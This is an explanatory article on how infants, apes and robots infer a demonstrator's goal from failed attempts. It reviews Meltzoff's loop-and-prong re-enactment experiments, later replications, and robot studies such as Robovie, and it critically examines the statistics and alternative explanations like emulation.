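# Inferring a demonstrator's intended goal from failed attempts in infants and robots

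## What can a failed attempt tell someone who watches it?

Goal inference from failed attempts is the ability to work out what someone was trying to do from actions that did not achieve it. People rely on it in everyday life. For example, someone who watches a neighbour jiggle a key in a lock understands that the neighbour wants to open the door, even though it stays shut. Developmental psychologists study when children acquire this ability, comparative psychologists look for it in apes and other animals, and roboticists try to build something like it into machines that learn by watching people.

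Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, devised a demonstration for 18-month-olds in which an adult tries three times to hang a nylon loop on a wooden prong that sticks out of a plastic screen. On the first try, the adult lets go too early and the loop falls to the left. On the second, it falls to the right. On the third, the adult releases it too low and it drops to the table directly under the prong. The child then gets a turn. An adult onlooker can easily tell what the demonstrator is trying to do, even though the loop never hangs on the prong.

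The demonstrator performs the action, and the observer, who may be a child, an ape or a robot, watches and then responds. If the demonstrator tries to hang a loop on a prong but drops it, the observer can copy the drop, avoid it, or hang the loop on the prong. Each response requires different knowledge.

Copying requires the least. The observer has to register the path of the hand and the moment of release, and turn them into movements of its own body. This is hard for a robot whose arm differs from a human one, and roboticists call it the correspondence problem. But a copier doesn't need to know what the loop is for, or that the attempt failed.

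To avoid repeating the drop, an observer must know that it was a failure, and the loop's fall alone doesn't show this. The observer has to learn it from a person who labels the attempt as bad or from a success signal, which is information, separate from the demonstrations, about whether the learner's own attempt worked. The observer can then treat the three drops as negative demonstrations, which are examples of what not to do. These give little guidance because they rule out only three places to let go of the loop. The observer also can't tell from them whether to avoid letting go at those places, letting go at all, or picking up the loop in the first place.

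Hanging the loop on the prong requires knowledge of the goal. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues point out that in this kind of task the infant must first imagine the result that the adult did not achieve and then produce it. An observer who can imagine that result needs no separate label for the failure, because a drop is a failure only by comparison with the goal. The positions of the misses also become informative, since they lie to the left of, to the right of and below a single spot. But the positions alone do not show what the goal is. Meltzoff makes this point about a companion demonstration, in which a stick misses a button to the left, then to the right, then too high. Someone who merely continued that pattern might expect a fourth miss, too low.

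### Movement, outcome, goal and intention

A failed attempt to hang a loop on a prong shows the difference between four things that people conflate in everyday talk about actions. The movement is what the body does, such as raising the hand and opening the fingers. The outcome is the resulting state of the world, with the loop on the table. The goal is the state the action is meant to bring about, whether or not it succeeds, which here is the loop on the prong. The intention is the demonstrator's mental commitment to a goal and to a way of reaching it.

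In *Goals and Targets*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill (2021) distinguishes goals from mere outcomes. He imagines swinging a little girl around, which makes her laugh and breaks a vase. The laughter and the broken vase are both outcomes, but only the laughter was the goal. Neither is a mental state, so an observer could in principle track goals without thinking about anyone's mind, which Butterfill calls pure goal tracking. He describes the reasoning, which he credits to the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and picks a best available means to it, while the observer starts from the means and looks for an outcome to which it would be a best available means.

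An observer who applied that rule literally to the loop would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator wanted it on the table, because opening the fingers to the left of the prong is an effective way to put it there. The observer has to allow for actions that serve their goals badly. Inverse planning can do this by finding the goal that best explains the actions of someone who plans imperfectly, as in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020).

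In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a plan of action that someone chooses and commits to in pursuit of a goal. Cutting a cardboard box can therefore be opening it or making kindling, depending on the person's goal. They use "goal" only for the representation in the person's head and call the state of the world "the desired result". Meltzoff, following the philosopher John Searle, also distinguishes a prior intention, which someone forms before acting ("I will do x"), from an intention in action, which is present in any purposeful movement, even a spur-of-the-moment one.

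These distinctions affect how much understanding we can credit to a successful observer. A child who hangs the loop may have grasped only that the action was directed at getting the loop onto the prong. Saying that the child attributed an intention to the adult is a stronger claim, because it means the child took the adult to have something in mind.

One goal can also serve another. Tomasello and colleagues describe someone who walks to a drawer to fetch a key, to open a box, to get a birthday present from Uncle Ralph. If the key is missing, an onlooker who wants to help could look for it, force the box open or telephone Uncle Ralph, depending on which goal they pursue. A movement can also be a goal in itself, as it is for a dancer. If the adult with the loop were playing a game of dropping things, each drop would have been a success and copying it would be the right response.

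### Why a success hides what the observer has learned

Suppose the adult hangs the loop on the first try and the child then does the same. The child may have copied the movement accurately, reproduced the outcome without paying attention to the hand, or worked out the goal and pursued it. All three leave the loop on the prong, so the child's success cannot show which one happened.

Suppose a child watches a demonstrator try to hang a loop on a prong and miss. A child who copies the movement lets go of the loop beside the prong, while one who reproduces the outcome puts it on the table, perhaps by sliding it there. Only a child who acts on the goal has a reason to hang it up. Meltzoff compares the method to asking adults to repeat what someone said. They tend to paraphrase, and their changes show how they understood it.

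Psychologists who run such tests use the term "target act" for the completed act that the adult appears to be attempting, and "re-enactment" for what the child then does with the objects. The adult is only pretending to try, and fails on purpose.

Even so, a failed attempt does not separate everything. It leaves goal and intention together, because both point to the prong. It also leaves open some routes to the target act on which the observer never considers what the adult was after:

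- Stimulus enhancement draws an observer to an object, or to part of it, because someone has handled it or moved it into view. A child whose attention the adult has drawn to the loop and the prong will play with them more, and may put them together by chance.
- An affordance is a use that an object's shape and structure make possible. A loop fits over a prong, and a child might discover as much by looking at the two.
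- Emulation is reproducing a result after learning about the objects, without copying the movements or reading the demonstrator's mind. An observer may learn from the demonstration how a loop hangs and falls, much as it could if a gust of wind had moved the loop.

### Four sources of failure

A loop can end up on the table for several reasons, and they justify different conclusions. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by asking whether the person intended to act at all, whether the actions went as planned, and whether actions that did go as planned achieved what the person wanted. Obstacles should be considered too, because they can stop someone who has planned and acted well.

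In cases of **poor execution**, the plan would have worked, but the demonstrator's hand or attention failed. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. One of Reason's examples is a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. A pharmacist who recognises the slip can recover the goal and the method, down to the exact dose. Likewise, if the adult with the loop has poor aim, the observer can keep everything in the demonstration except the aim. Some slips, though, look to an observer like a different action done correctly. Norman gives the case of a driver who heads for the fish shop by a route almost identical to the way home, misses the turning and drives home instead.

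In a **mistaken plan**, the demonstrator acts exactly as intended, but the actions could not have worked. In Reason's example, a physician applies the wrong formula when adjusting a drug dose for a patient with kidney trouble. An observer can still tell that the physician wanted a suitable dose, but should not copy the method and can learn little about the right dose from the one written down. The equivalent at the table would be an adult who presses the loop flat against the screen and expects it to stick. The observer has to consider what the demonstrator believes, because the actions reflect what the demonstrator thinks will work.

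A person can also pursue the wrong goal. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, allow for this in a mathematical model of how people infer goals. The simulated person may confuse a goal with a similar one, plan badly for lack of time or mental effort, or fumble the action. If someone mixes up two pegs and hangs a coat neatly on the wrong one, the action itself is done well, so an observer who reads it correctly will still be wrong about which peg the person wanted.

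An attempt may fail because of an obstacle, such as a stuck lid or a locked box. The observer can still adopt the demonstrator's goal, and can copy the method too if the obstacle is absent from its own situation. Otherwise the same method will fail again.

An object can also fall by accident during some other action. Suppose the adult is clearing the table, and the loop slides off a tray and lands under the prong. The outcome is exactly the same as in the third drop of the demonstration, but the adult was not trying to hang the loop, so there is no act to complete. The observer learns that the fall was unintended and must look for the goal in the surrounding activity, which was clearing up. An observer who responded by hanging the loop on the prong would be over-attributing, which means ascribing a goal that the person did not have or being more confident in a goal than the evidence allows.

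A single drop is compatible with all four explanations, but the behaviour around it can help distinguish them. Tomasello and colleagues list signs of effort, the direction of gaze, and the emotional reaction, which is often disappointment after a failed attempt and surprise after an accident. They add that people who fail tend to persist and to vary their efforts. Repetition is therefore informative. Three drops in different places, all close to the prong, are hard to explain as accidents while tidying. If the three drops were identical, they would better fit a mistaken plan or a wish to have the loop on the table.

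### Actions, results and goals

Psychologists have many names for the possible responses to a demonstration and have not always used them consistently. Malinda Carpenter and Josep Call, who study social learning in children and apes, proposed starting from the information that an observer takes up. *Three sources of information in social learning* (Call and Carpenter, 2002), an early statement of the proposal, divides what a demonstration offers into actions, results and goals. In the terms above, actions are movements and results are outcomes. In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call liken these elements to atoms and the traditional categories to molecules made from them. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the three drops.

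| What the observer takes up | Traditional term | Response to the three drops |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | Mimicry | Lifts the loop and lets go beside the prong |
| Result only | Emulation | Gets the loop onto the table by any movement |
| Goal only | Goal emulation | Gets the loop onto the prong by any movement |
| Action, result and goal | Imitative learning | Impossible in full, since result and goal conflict |

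As the last row shows, an observer can reproduce the action, the result and the goal together after a success, but has to give up at least one of them after a failure. For example, a child who lifts the loop just as the adult did and then places it correctly has kept the goal and most of the action but not the result.

Carpenter and Call see two advantages in counting elements. First, an observer can shift attention between elements from one task to the next, or even between trials of the same task, so calling a species an "imitator" or "emulator" leaves out too much. Second, the elements can be divided further. Actions can be anything from the general movement to the position of the fingers, and goals include both kinds of intention that Searle distinguished.

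They later added context as a fourth element, because it changes how an observer should interpret the other three. If the lid of the observer's own box sticks, copying the demonstrator's action perfectly will not open the box. If the food at the end of a rake is rotten, the person pulling the rake is probably not trying to get it.

The same questions arise when people teach a robot by showing it what to do, which roboticists call learning from demonstration. The robot typically uses the examples to form a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of ‘what to imitate’*, ask which aspects of a demonstration such a robot should copy, and give the example of a person who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot told to imitate him might reasonably use its own foot. But if the man used his foot because his arms are broken, a robot with working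 hands might do better to use those. A policy that only reproduces the demonstrated movements would use the foot in both cases. It would also drop the loop after being shown three failed attempts in which the demonstrator dropped it.

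## Do infants complete acts they have only seen fail?

After watching an adult try three times to hang a loop on a prong and drop it each time, most 18-month-olds pick up the loop and hang it on the prong themselves. Meltzoff reported this in 1995 after two experiments. In one, he compared infants who saw failed attempts with infants who saw successful attempts or none. In the other, he replaced the adult with a machine that made the same movements.

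### Five objects and forty children

Meltzoff's laboratory built five sets of objects, so no child could have played with them before. He wanted several kinds of act because infants might understand some failures more easily than others. An adult who strains to pull something apart is visibly making an effort, for example, while an adult who drops a loop beside a prong is not. The adult failed three times with each set:

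- The dumbbell consists of two wooden cubes joined by plastic tubes, one of which fits so tightly inside the other that it takes considerable force to separate them. The adult held the cubes and pulled outward, but one hand slipped off the end, first on the left, then on the right, then on the left again.
- The box has a recessed button that sounds a buzzer, and comes with a wooden stick for pressing it. The adult missed the button with the stick every time, so the buzzer never sounded.
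- The adult dropped the loop beside or below the prong, as described earlier.
- The cylinder is a container for a string of beads. The adult let only the tip of the string cross the rim before releasing it, then released it too far forward, then scraped a loosely closed fist over the opening. The beads fell outside each time.
- The plastic square has a hole that fits over a short upright dowel. The adult tilted the square and missed the dowel to the left, to the right and in front.

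All forty children were within a week of 18 months old. Each sat on a parent's lap across a table from the adult and could not reach the objects during the demonstration. Meltzoff assigned the children at random to four groups of ten. One group saw the failed attempts, and another saw the adult perform each target act three times. A baseline group saw no demonstration, to measure how often children discover the target act from the objects alone. For the fourth group, the adult handled the objects for just as long but neither performed nor attempted the target act. For instance, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inward or slid the loop along the edge of the screen past the prong. If stimulus enhancement from the adult's handling were enough to prompt the target act, this group should have produced it as often as the children who saw the failed attempts.

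The adult never told the children to copy him and gave no verbal or facial sign of having failed. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object, starting from the first touch. A coder judged from video whether each child produced the target act, without knowing which demonstration the child had seen.

### What the children did

Children who saw only failed attempts produced an average of 4.00 of the five target acts, about as many as children who saw full demonstrations (3.80). The averages were 1.20 at baseline and 1.00 after neutral handling. The table shows how many of the ten children in each group produced each act.

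| Object | Failed attempts | Full demonstration | Baseline | Neutral handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Box and stick | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Loop and prong | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Cylinder and beads | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Square and dowel | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

These averages do not depend on a few exceptional children. Every child who saw failed attempts or full demonstrations produced at least two target acts, and no child in the other two groups produced more than three. Only the square caused difficulty, including for children who had watched the adult succeed with it. Meltzoff concluded from the videotapes that the children lacked the dexterity to fit its hole over the dowel easily.

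Meltzoff found no significant difference between the two groups' mean scores of 4.00 and 3.80, but with only ten children in each group, this does not show that failed attempts and full demonstrations work equally well. Scores varied so much within each group that he could have missed a true difference of nearly one target act. The advantage of failed attempts over baseline and neutral handling is much larger, at nearly three acts out of five.

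The children also acted quickly. Those who saw failed attempts took an average of 5.10 seconds to produce a target act (the paper's discussion gives 5.01), which was not significantly different from the 3.97 seconds after full demonstrations. They also did not need several rounds to learn what the adult wanted. With the first object, eight of the ten children in each of these groups produced the target act, compared with 5 of the 20 children in the baseline and neutral-handling groups combined. The paper gives the last figure as 20%, but 5 out of 20 is 25%, and the reported test statistic matches the count.

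Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that the children were trying to copy the failure and produced the target act by accident. One reason is that missing was physically easier than succeeding, since a badly aimed square slides off the dowel. He also noticed that when a child's hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder and stopped only when the halves came apart. A child who was trying to copy a slip would have had no reason to continue.

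Eighteen-month-olds will also copy movements that achieve nothing. Nine of the ten children in the neutral-handling group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, and the group averaged 2.60 out of five. Only two of the other thirty children made any of these movements. So the children who saw the loop fall could probably have dropped it too, if they had thought dropping it was the goal.

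However, Meltzoff did not count copies of the failed attempts. A child who missed the prong once and then hung the loop within the 20 seconds scored the same as a child who hung it immediately. His evidence that the children rarely found the target act by trial and error comes from their short response times and his own review of the tapes.

### A person and a machine

The first experiment does not show whether the children needed to see a person. Seeing anything pull outward on both ends of a dumbbell might be enough to suggest pulling it apart. Meltzoff tested this with sixty more 18-month-olds, using only the dumbbell.

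Thirty children watched a woman pull on the dumbbell and lose her grip. The other thirty watched a mechanical device, a small box with two upright arms that each ended in a pair of pincers. The pincers held the dumbbell where the woman's fingers had held it, and a hidden experimenter moved the arms. As the pincers slid off one end, a light spring closed them, much as a person's fingers close when they slip off an object. The dumbbell was pulled apart by 60% of the children who saw the human demonstration and 10% of those who saw the mechanical one. Children in both groups watched for more than 98% of the demonstration, and none fussed or turned to a parent, so fear and boredom are poor explanations for the difference.

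Both groups saw the dumbbell and the things gripping it move in closely matched ways. If the movement alone had been enough to suggest the target act, the children should have done about equally well after either demonstration.

The comparison does not isolate why the person mattered. A woman has a face, eyes and hands like the child's own, and children have often seen people do useful things with objects. Any of these differences could lead a child to look for a goal, and could also affect where the child looks. A child who has never seen mechanical pincers may watch them rather than the dumbbell. Meltzoff recorded how long the children watched the display but not which part they watched.

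Another problem is that no group saw the machine succeed, so we cannot tell whether the children saw no goal in its movements or simply did not treat it as something to learn from. If children had seen the pincers pull the dumbbell apart and still not copied them, we would conclude from the 10% that 18-month-olds don't learn from this kind of machine, whether it succeeds or fails. The 10% is no higher than the rates in the first experiment for children who had seen no attempt, which were two of ten at baseline and four of ten after neutral handling, so the children seem to have learned nothing useful about the dumbbell from the mechanical demonstration.

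Meltzoff argues that 18-month-olds interpret what people do, but not what the machine does, in terms of goals. He doubts that they consider the adult's prior intentions, and his data do not show whether they attribute an intention in action or only a goal.

### Why the results at 12 months differ

Meltzoff suspected that younger infants would find the task harder. He proposed that infants first understand attempts to move the body, then attempts to act on an object, and later attempts to use one object on another, as when the adult aims a stick at a button. He placed the second step at around 9 to 12 months, when infants begin to look to other people for information about unfamiliar objects, and pointed to a sharp change in their understanding of tools at 15 to 18 months.

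Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, compared 12-month-olds with 18-month-olds. The 18-month-olds completed the acts they had seen fail, as Meltzoff's had, but the 12-month-olds seldom did.

Bellagamba and Tomasello also showed some infants only the end state, such as the two halves of the dumbbell lying apart on the table. Infants of both ages produced the target act less often after seeing only this result than after seeing the whole action. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, report that the end state was also less effective than the failed attempts. A failed attempt shows where the hands go and which way they pull, though not the result, and the 18-month-olds evidently made better use of this than of seeing only the separated halves.

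Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn showed in *Inferring the goals of a nonhuman agent* (2001) that 15-month-old infants can complete acts they have only seen a nonhuman demonstrator try and fail to do. This result suggested that the ability appears shortly after the first birthday.

Nielsen (2009), in *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts*, found that 12-month-olds also complete acts they have only seen fail. He tested 44 infants with new objects designed to make the possible results of the adult's actions easy for infants to identify. Infants who saw failed attempts produced the intended outcome as often as those who saw completed acts, and significantly more often than those who saw the adult handle the objects in other ways or who saw no demonstration.

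The most likely reason for the disagreement is the difference in objects. A 12-month-old may understand that the adult has a goal but struggle to imagine the missing result or to produce it. Nielsen's objects made the result easier to imagine and may also have made it easier to produce. Meltzoff's dumbbell takes a hard pull, and about half of the 18-month-olds who had seen a demonstration failed with his square, so a 12-month-old might know what to do with these objects but be unable to do it. Since the contrasting results come from different studies with different objects, they don't show how much each difficulty contributed.

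Separate evidence suggests that 12-month-olds understand something about goals when they don't have to imagine an unseen result. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) had an adult make a toy dog enter a house by jumping down the chimney. For half of the 32 infants, the door was locked, and the adult made the dog nudge it twice before using the chimney. For the others, the door was open, but the dog used the chimney anyway. All the infants saw the dog inside the house, so they knew the outcome. Every infant then got a turn with the door open. Of the 16 who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 13 used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door. Infants were apparently more likely to copy the chimney route when the adult had chosen it freely than when she had no alternative. The difference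 appeared only in the second trial, which makes the result less secure.

Nielsen's choice of objects also makes his result harder to interpret. The more obvious an object's use is, the less an infant needs to learn from the adult. Comparison groups showed that infants who saw no attempt produced the outcome less often, so seeing the attempt must have helped. It may have revealed the adult's goal, or it may only have drawn the infants' attention to one of several things they could already see how to do.

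The age when infants pass the test therefore depends on what they have to imagine and what they have to do with their hands. Failure at 12 months with one set of objects is weak evidence that infants of that age cannot infer an unfulfilled goal.

### Which demonstrators count?

In a later handbook chapter, Meltzoff and Williamson say the re-enactment test shows that infants can infer unfulfilled goals from "intentional, human action". Johnson and her colleagues used a demonstrator that was not human and only appeared intentional. Itakura (2008), in *Development of Mentalizing and Communication*, describes it as an orangutan-like object with eyes and a nose but no mouth. It seemed to move by itself and responded to what the infants did. The 15-month-olds completed the acts it left unfinished and directed more communicative behaviour towards it than towards a similar object that had no face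 and did not act like a living thing.

A human body is therefore not necessary. But the orangutan-like agent shared eyes and responsive behaviour with a person, and either might have led the infants to treat it as having goals.

Itakura and his colleagues tried to separate the two with Robovie, a robot with eyes and mechanical arms. They showed children aged 24 to 35 months a video in which Robovie either succeeded or failed with objects modelled on Meltzoff's. When it succeeded, it pulled a dumbbell apart, put beads into a cup and hung an elastic band on a peg. When it failed, the dumbbell stayed whole, the beads dropped outside the cup and the band fell on the table. An adult was present in every video. Robovie made eye contact with the adult before and after the action in only some versions, but the adult behaved the same way in all of them. A fifth group of children got the objects without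 seeing a video.

Children copied the robot Robovie's successes whether or not it had made eye contact, but completed its failed attempts only if it had. Itakura concludes that the robot has to use its eyes in an interaction with someone, not just have them.

Meltzoff's machine experiment had no equivalent of the successful videos. The children copied Robovie's successful acts even when it made no eye contact, so their response to its failures cannot come from a general reluctance to learn from machines. This does not fully repair the earlier experiment, because an 18-month-old might still ignore pincers that succeeded. The children who watched Robovie were at least six months older than Meltzoff's, and they watched a video of a robot with a face instead of bare pincers on a table.

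It is also unclear how eye contact produced its effect. It may have persuaded the children that Robovie was something that could have goals. Or the glances at the adult before and after the action may have helped the children see where the action began and ended, or made them watch more closely. Attention could matter more after a failure than after a success, because a failed act does not leave the intended result in view. The experiment also does not show that gaze is the only cue that would work. A voice or a timely response to the child might have had the same effect.

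*Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of robots and children under three. It found that young children learned from robots in some situations but not in others, and often understood a robot better when it interacted with people and responded to them. This is consistent with the effect of Robovie's gaze. The review included only robots with eyes, though, so it cannot show whether children would see a goal in the failures of a responsive machine without eyes.

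### How well the finding has held up

Since 1995, several research teams have repeated the re-enactment test, but most changed something important. Johnson and her colleagues changed the demonstrator, and Nielsen changed the objects and tested younger infants. *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues, 2012) used a video instead of a live adult with children aged 18 and 24 months. These variations help establish when the effect occurs but are less useful for measuring how large it is under the original conditions.

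Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated the basic result with 18-month-olds. Huang and colleagues nearly repeated the original procedure, testing forty 19-month-olds in London with replicas of all five objects and three of Meltzoff's four conditions. None of these studies is a large preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Meltzoff's first experiment, Nielsen's study and Huang and colleagues' first experiment each had 40 to 44 infants divided among four groups. With groups that small, researchers can detect an advantage as big as the one Meltzoff found over his control groups, but they can estimate its size only roughly and would struggle to show that two kinds of demonstration work equally well.

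That limitation matters for interpreting Huang and colleagues' most troublesome result. Some infants saw the objects before and after the target act, while a screen hid what the adult did in between. Over the full 20 seconds, these infants produced as many target acts as infants who had watched the adult try and fail.

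## Could infants complete the act without reading the adult's intention?

The infants whose view the screen blocked had no failed attempt to interpret. Huang and colleagues included them to test whether the failed attempts in Meltzoff's experiment could have taught infants enough about the objects to produce the target act, even if the infants didn't consider what the adult wanted.

### Beads on the rim

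When the adult failed to put the beads into the cylinder, the end of the string crossed the rim before the beads fell to the table. In neutral handling, the beads fell beside the cylinder without touching it. So infants who saw the failed attempts saw both an adult apparently trying to do something and the beads touching the cylinder.

That contact could lead an infant to the target act through stimulus enhancement, by drawing attention to the beads and the rim. An infant who then plays with the beads around the rim of an open container will probably drop them in before long. In emulation, the infant may instead learn from the contact that the string of beads is thin enough to fit inside the hollow cylinder, and then put it in because that is interesting to do. Neither explanation requires the infant to notice that the adult was trying to do anything.

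Infants could have picked up a similar clue from the plastic square. In neutral handling, the adult held it upright and moved it along the base. In the failed attempts, the adult brought it down almost flat with its hole just beside the dowel, nearly as in a success. Meltzoff's neutral-handling group shows that watching an adult touch the objects is not enough to prompt the target act, but it does not show whether watching an adult nearly fit them together is.

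### Seeing the result, or seeing the parts close together

In their first experiment, with 19-month-olds, Huang and colleagues showed one group the objects for 10 seconds, performed the target act behind a cardboard barrier, and then removed the barrier to show the result for another 10 seconds. For the box, these infants only heard the buzzer.

The second experiment tested forty 17-month-olds and replaced neutral handling with a new demonstration. The adult held the loop still about a centimetre from the prong for 10 seconds, then put it back on the table. The adult did the same with the other objects, holding the beads above the cylinder and the stick above the button. The adult did this only once per object, because infants might have interpreted repeated approaches as repeated attempts.

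Huang and colleagues counted target acts over the full 20 seconds, as Meltzoff had, but also recorded what each infant did first. They reasoned that an infant who learned what to do from the demonstration should do it straight away, while one who discovers it by playing will do other things first. The table shows the average percentage of the five target acts that infants produced.

| Demonstration | 19 months, within 20 seconds | 19 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 seconds | 17 months, first action |
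|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% | 28% |
| Neutral handling | 25% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

Infants who saw failed attempts did not produce significantly more target acts than infants who saw the start and end states or the parts held close together. Huang and colleagues concluded that emulation and stimulus enhancement could account for Meltzoff's result. They prefer this explanation because it is simpler, requiring the infant to represent only the properties of objects and not what another person has in mind. They do not claim that infants ignore adults' intentions in everyday life, where voices and facial expressions provide much more information.

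### How much do the similar scores prove?

With ten infants per group, this comparison is also imprecise. In the first experiment, infants who saw failed attempts scored 6 percentage points higher than those who saw the start and end states. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations runs from 19 points lower to 31 points higher. The failed-attempt group scored 29 points higher than the group that saw neutral handling, so the data do not rule out an equally large advantage over the start-and-end-state group.

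The start-and-end-state group did not differ significantly from the failed-attempt group or the neutral-handling group, although those two groups differed significantly from each other. A non-significant difference therefore can't be taken to mean that two groups were equal.

The second experiment had no neutral-handling group, so it cannot show how many target acts the 17-month-olds would have produced after seeing the adult handle the objects in an irrelevant way. The 25% from the first experiment is only a rough guide, because those infants were about two months older. The overall difference between the four groups in target acts within 20 seconds was also not significant (p = .064). Even the 26-point gap between full demonstrations and failed attempts was not significant, so this experiment could miss a difference that large.

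The two groups also had different things to work out. The start-and-end-state group saw the loop hanging on the prong and had to find a way to get it there, while the failed-attempt group saw the loop approach the prong and had to supply the result. Similar scores therefore do not show that both groups solved the problem in the same way.

After hearing the buzzer, some infants in the start-and-end-state group pressed the button with a finger instead of the stick. They were clearly using what they had learned about the result, as emulation predicts. Huang and colleagues scored these finger presses separately, so the group's 48% may understate how often its infants reproduced the result. The presses show that infants can emulate a result they have seen or heard, but they don't show that infants do so when the result never occurs.

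The comparison in which the adult holds the parts close together is hard to interpret for another reason. An adult who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong for 10 seconds looks about to hang it up. Infants in this group may therefore also have inferred a goal, which the comparison was meant to exclude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that infants saw the loop move towards the prong and could have learned from its path.

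The explanation doesn't fit the dumbbell, because its target act is to pull the parts away from each other. In the second experiment, the adult could only hold it still by its ends. In Meltzoff's experiment, infants pulled the dumbbell apart more often after failed attempts than in either control group, which seeing parts close together cannot explain. The direction of the adult's pull might explain it, but then the simpler account needs one explanation for the beads and another for the dumbbell, whereas inferring the adult's goal would explain both.

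### What infants did first

The infants' first actions are harder to explain under Meltzoff's interpretation. After a full demonstration, infants began with the target act about 60% of the time in both experiments. After failed attempts, they did so 32% of the time at 19 months and 24% at 17 months, and neither rate was significantly higher than in any comparison group. If these infants knew that the adult wanted the loop on the prong, we would expect more of them to start by putting it there.

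Only 6% of infants' first actions after failed attempts resembled the adult's failures, while 58% at 19 months and 66% at 17 months were something else entirely. If infants had known the goal but not how to move, because only the full-demonstration group had seen the whole movement, they should have aimed for the prong and produced many near misses. The full-demonstration group had the same new toys and explored them less, which counts against the idea that infants, whom nobody had asked to copy, wanted to explore a new toy before doing what the adult had tried to do.

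Any exploration was brief. The 19-month-olds who produced target acts took an average of 5.91 seconds after failed attempts, compared with 5.41 seconds after full demonstrations and 10.91 seconds after neutral handling. The 17-month-olds' speed did not differ significantly across conditions. Huang and colleagues consider the order of actions a better measure than their timing, but an infant who turns a loop over for a couple of seconds and then hangs it on the prong could have known the goal from the start.

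Huang and colleagues also argue from what infants did not copy. The adult's movements in neutral handling were deliberate and successful, so infants who copy what adults mean to do should copy these too. Infants did so in only 6% of first actions, or 10% when the second action is included. Huang and colleagues suggest that infants mostly reproduce acts that suit the shape of the objects, such as putting beads in a container.

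Meltzoff's neutral-handling group, however, copied about half of the arbitrary movements. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since Meltzoff counted anything infants did within 20 seconds. The London infants may also have been less willing to copy pointless movements, though they were not poor imitators in general, since their 76% after full demonstrations matches Meltzoff's result exactly. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the rarity of copying in London is weak evidence against the idea that infants respond to intentions.

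### Removing the adult from the video

Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, tested more directly whether the objects' movements are enough for infants to complete the act. They filmed the demonstrations with versions of Meltzoff's five objects and digitally erased either the adult or the part of the object that moved. They tested 17-month-olds in Taiwan, after checking that infants this age could learn the acts from a video.

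Their study separates several processes that psychologists have called emulation. In end-state emulation, an infant reproduces a result because it is appealing. In goal emulation, the infant reproduces it because it was the demonstrator's goal. In object movement re-enactment, seeing an object move towards an interesting result prompts the infant to make it move that way again. In affordance learning, the infant learns from the movement what the object can do. Only goal emulation requires the infant to attribute a goal to anyone.

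Forty infants each saw one of four videos. When the video showed no adult and the stick rose and pressed the button by itself, infants produced 64% of target acts within 20 seconds, compared with 60% for the complete video. When the stick was missing and the adult's hands went through the motions without it, infants produced 30%, not significantly more than the 16% for those who saw only the objects at rest. This result does not show that infants ignore hands, because a hand moving without the object it should be holding is a kind of mime, which may be too difficult for a 17-month-old to interpret.

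Huang and Charman then showed infants videos of the failed attempts with the adult erased. In one, the stick rose, moved towards the box and came down beside the button three times in each showing, and the buzzer never sounded. The ten infants who watched these videos produced 56% of target acts, compared with 60% for ten others who saw the objects move successfully without an adult. The infants who saw the failed attempts began with the target act 32% of the time, the same as the London 19-month-olds who had watched a live adult fail. Both of their results were significantly higher than those of infants who had seen only the objects at rest.

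This is the best evidence for the simpler explanation, because infants completed the acts without seeing anyone try to perform them. But no group watched the failed attempts on video with the adult still visible, so we cannot tell whether seeing the adult would have helped. The comparison with the London infants is only suggestive, since those infants differed in age and country and saw a live demonstration.

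Infants may still have inferred a goal when the adult was erased from the video. Each video began with a still picture of the adult's hands beside the objects, so infants could have connected the movement with a person. A stick that rises from a table and repeatedly comes down near a button may also look as though it is trying to press the button.

The results for the dumbbell again differed from those for the other objects. In the failed-attempt video, it rose and moved through the air in one piece, with no sign that it could come apart. None of the ten infants pulled it apart as their first action, although four did so within 20 seconds. This might help explain why Meltzoff's mechanical pincers had so little effect, since he tested them only with the dumbbell. Infants may be able to learn from the path of the beads that they fit in the cylinder, but may need to see a person's effort to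 learn that the dumbbell should separate. The evidence for this is weak, because only three of ten infants separated the dumbbell in Huang and Charman's second experiment, even after a complete video of an adult succeeding.

### Goals without minds

The dispute so far is between learning about objects and reading an adult's intention. The planning in reverse described earlier offers a third possibility, because it requires infants to think about goals but not minds. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes it as a way of relating three things in the world: an action, the future state it leads to, and the physical constraints of the situation, such as a wall in the way. Infants treat the future state as the goal if the action is an efficient way to reach it given those constraints. If they know any two of these, they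 can infer the third.

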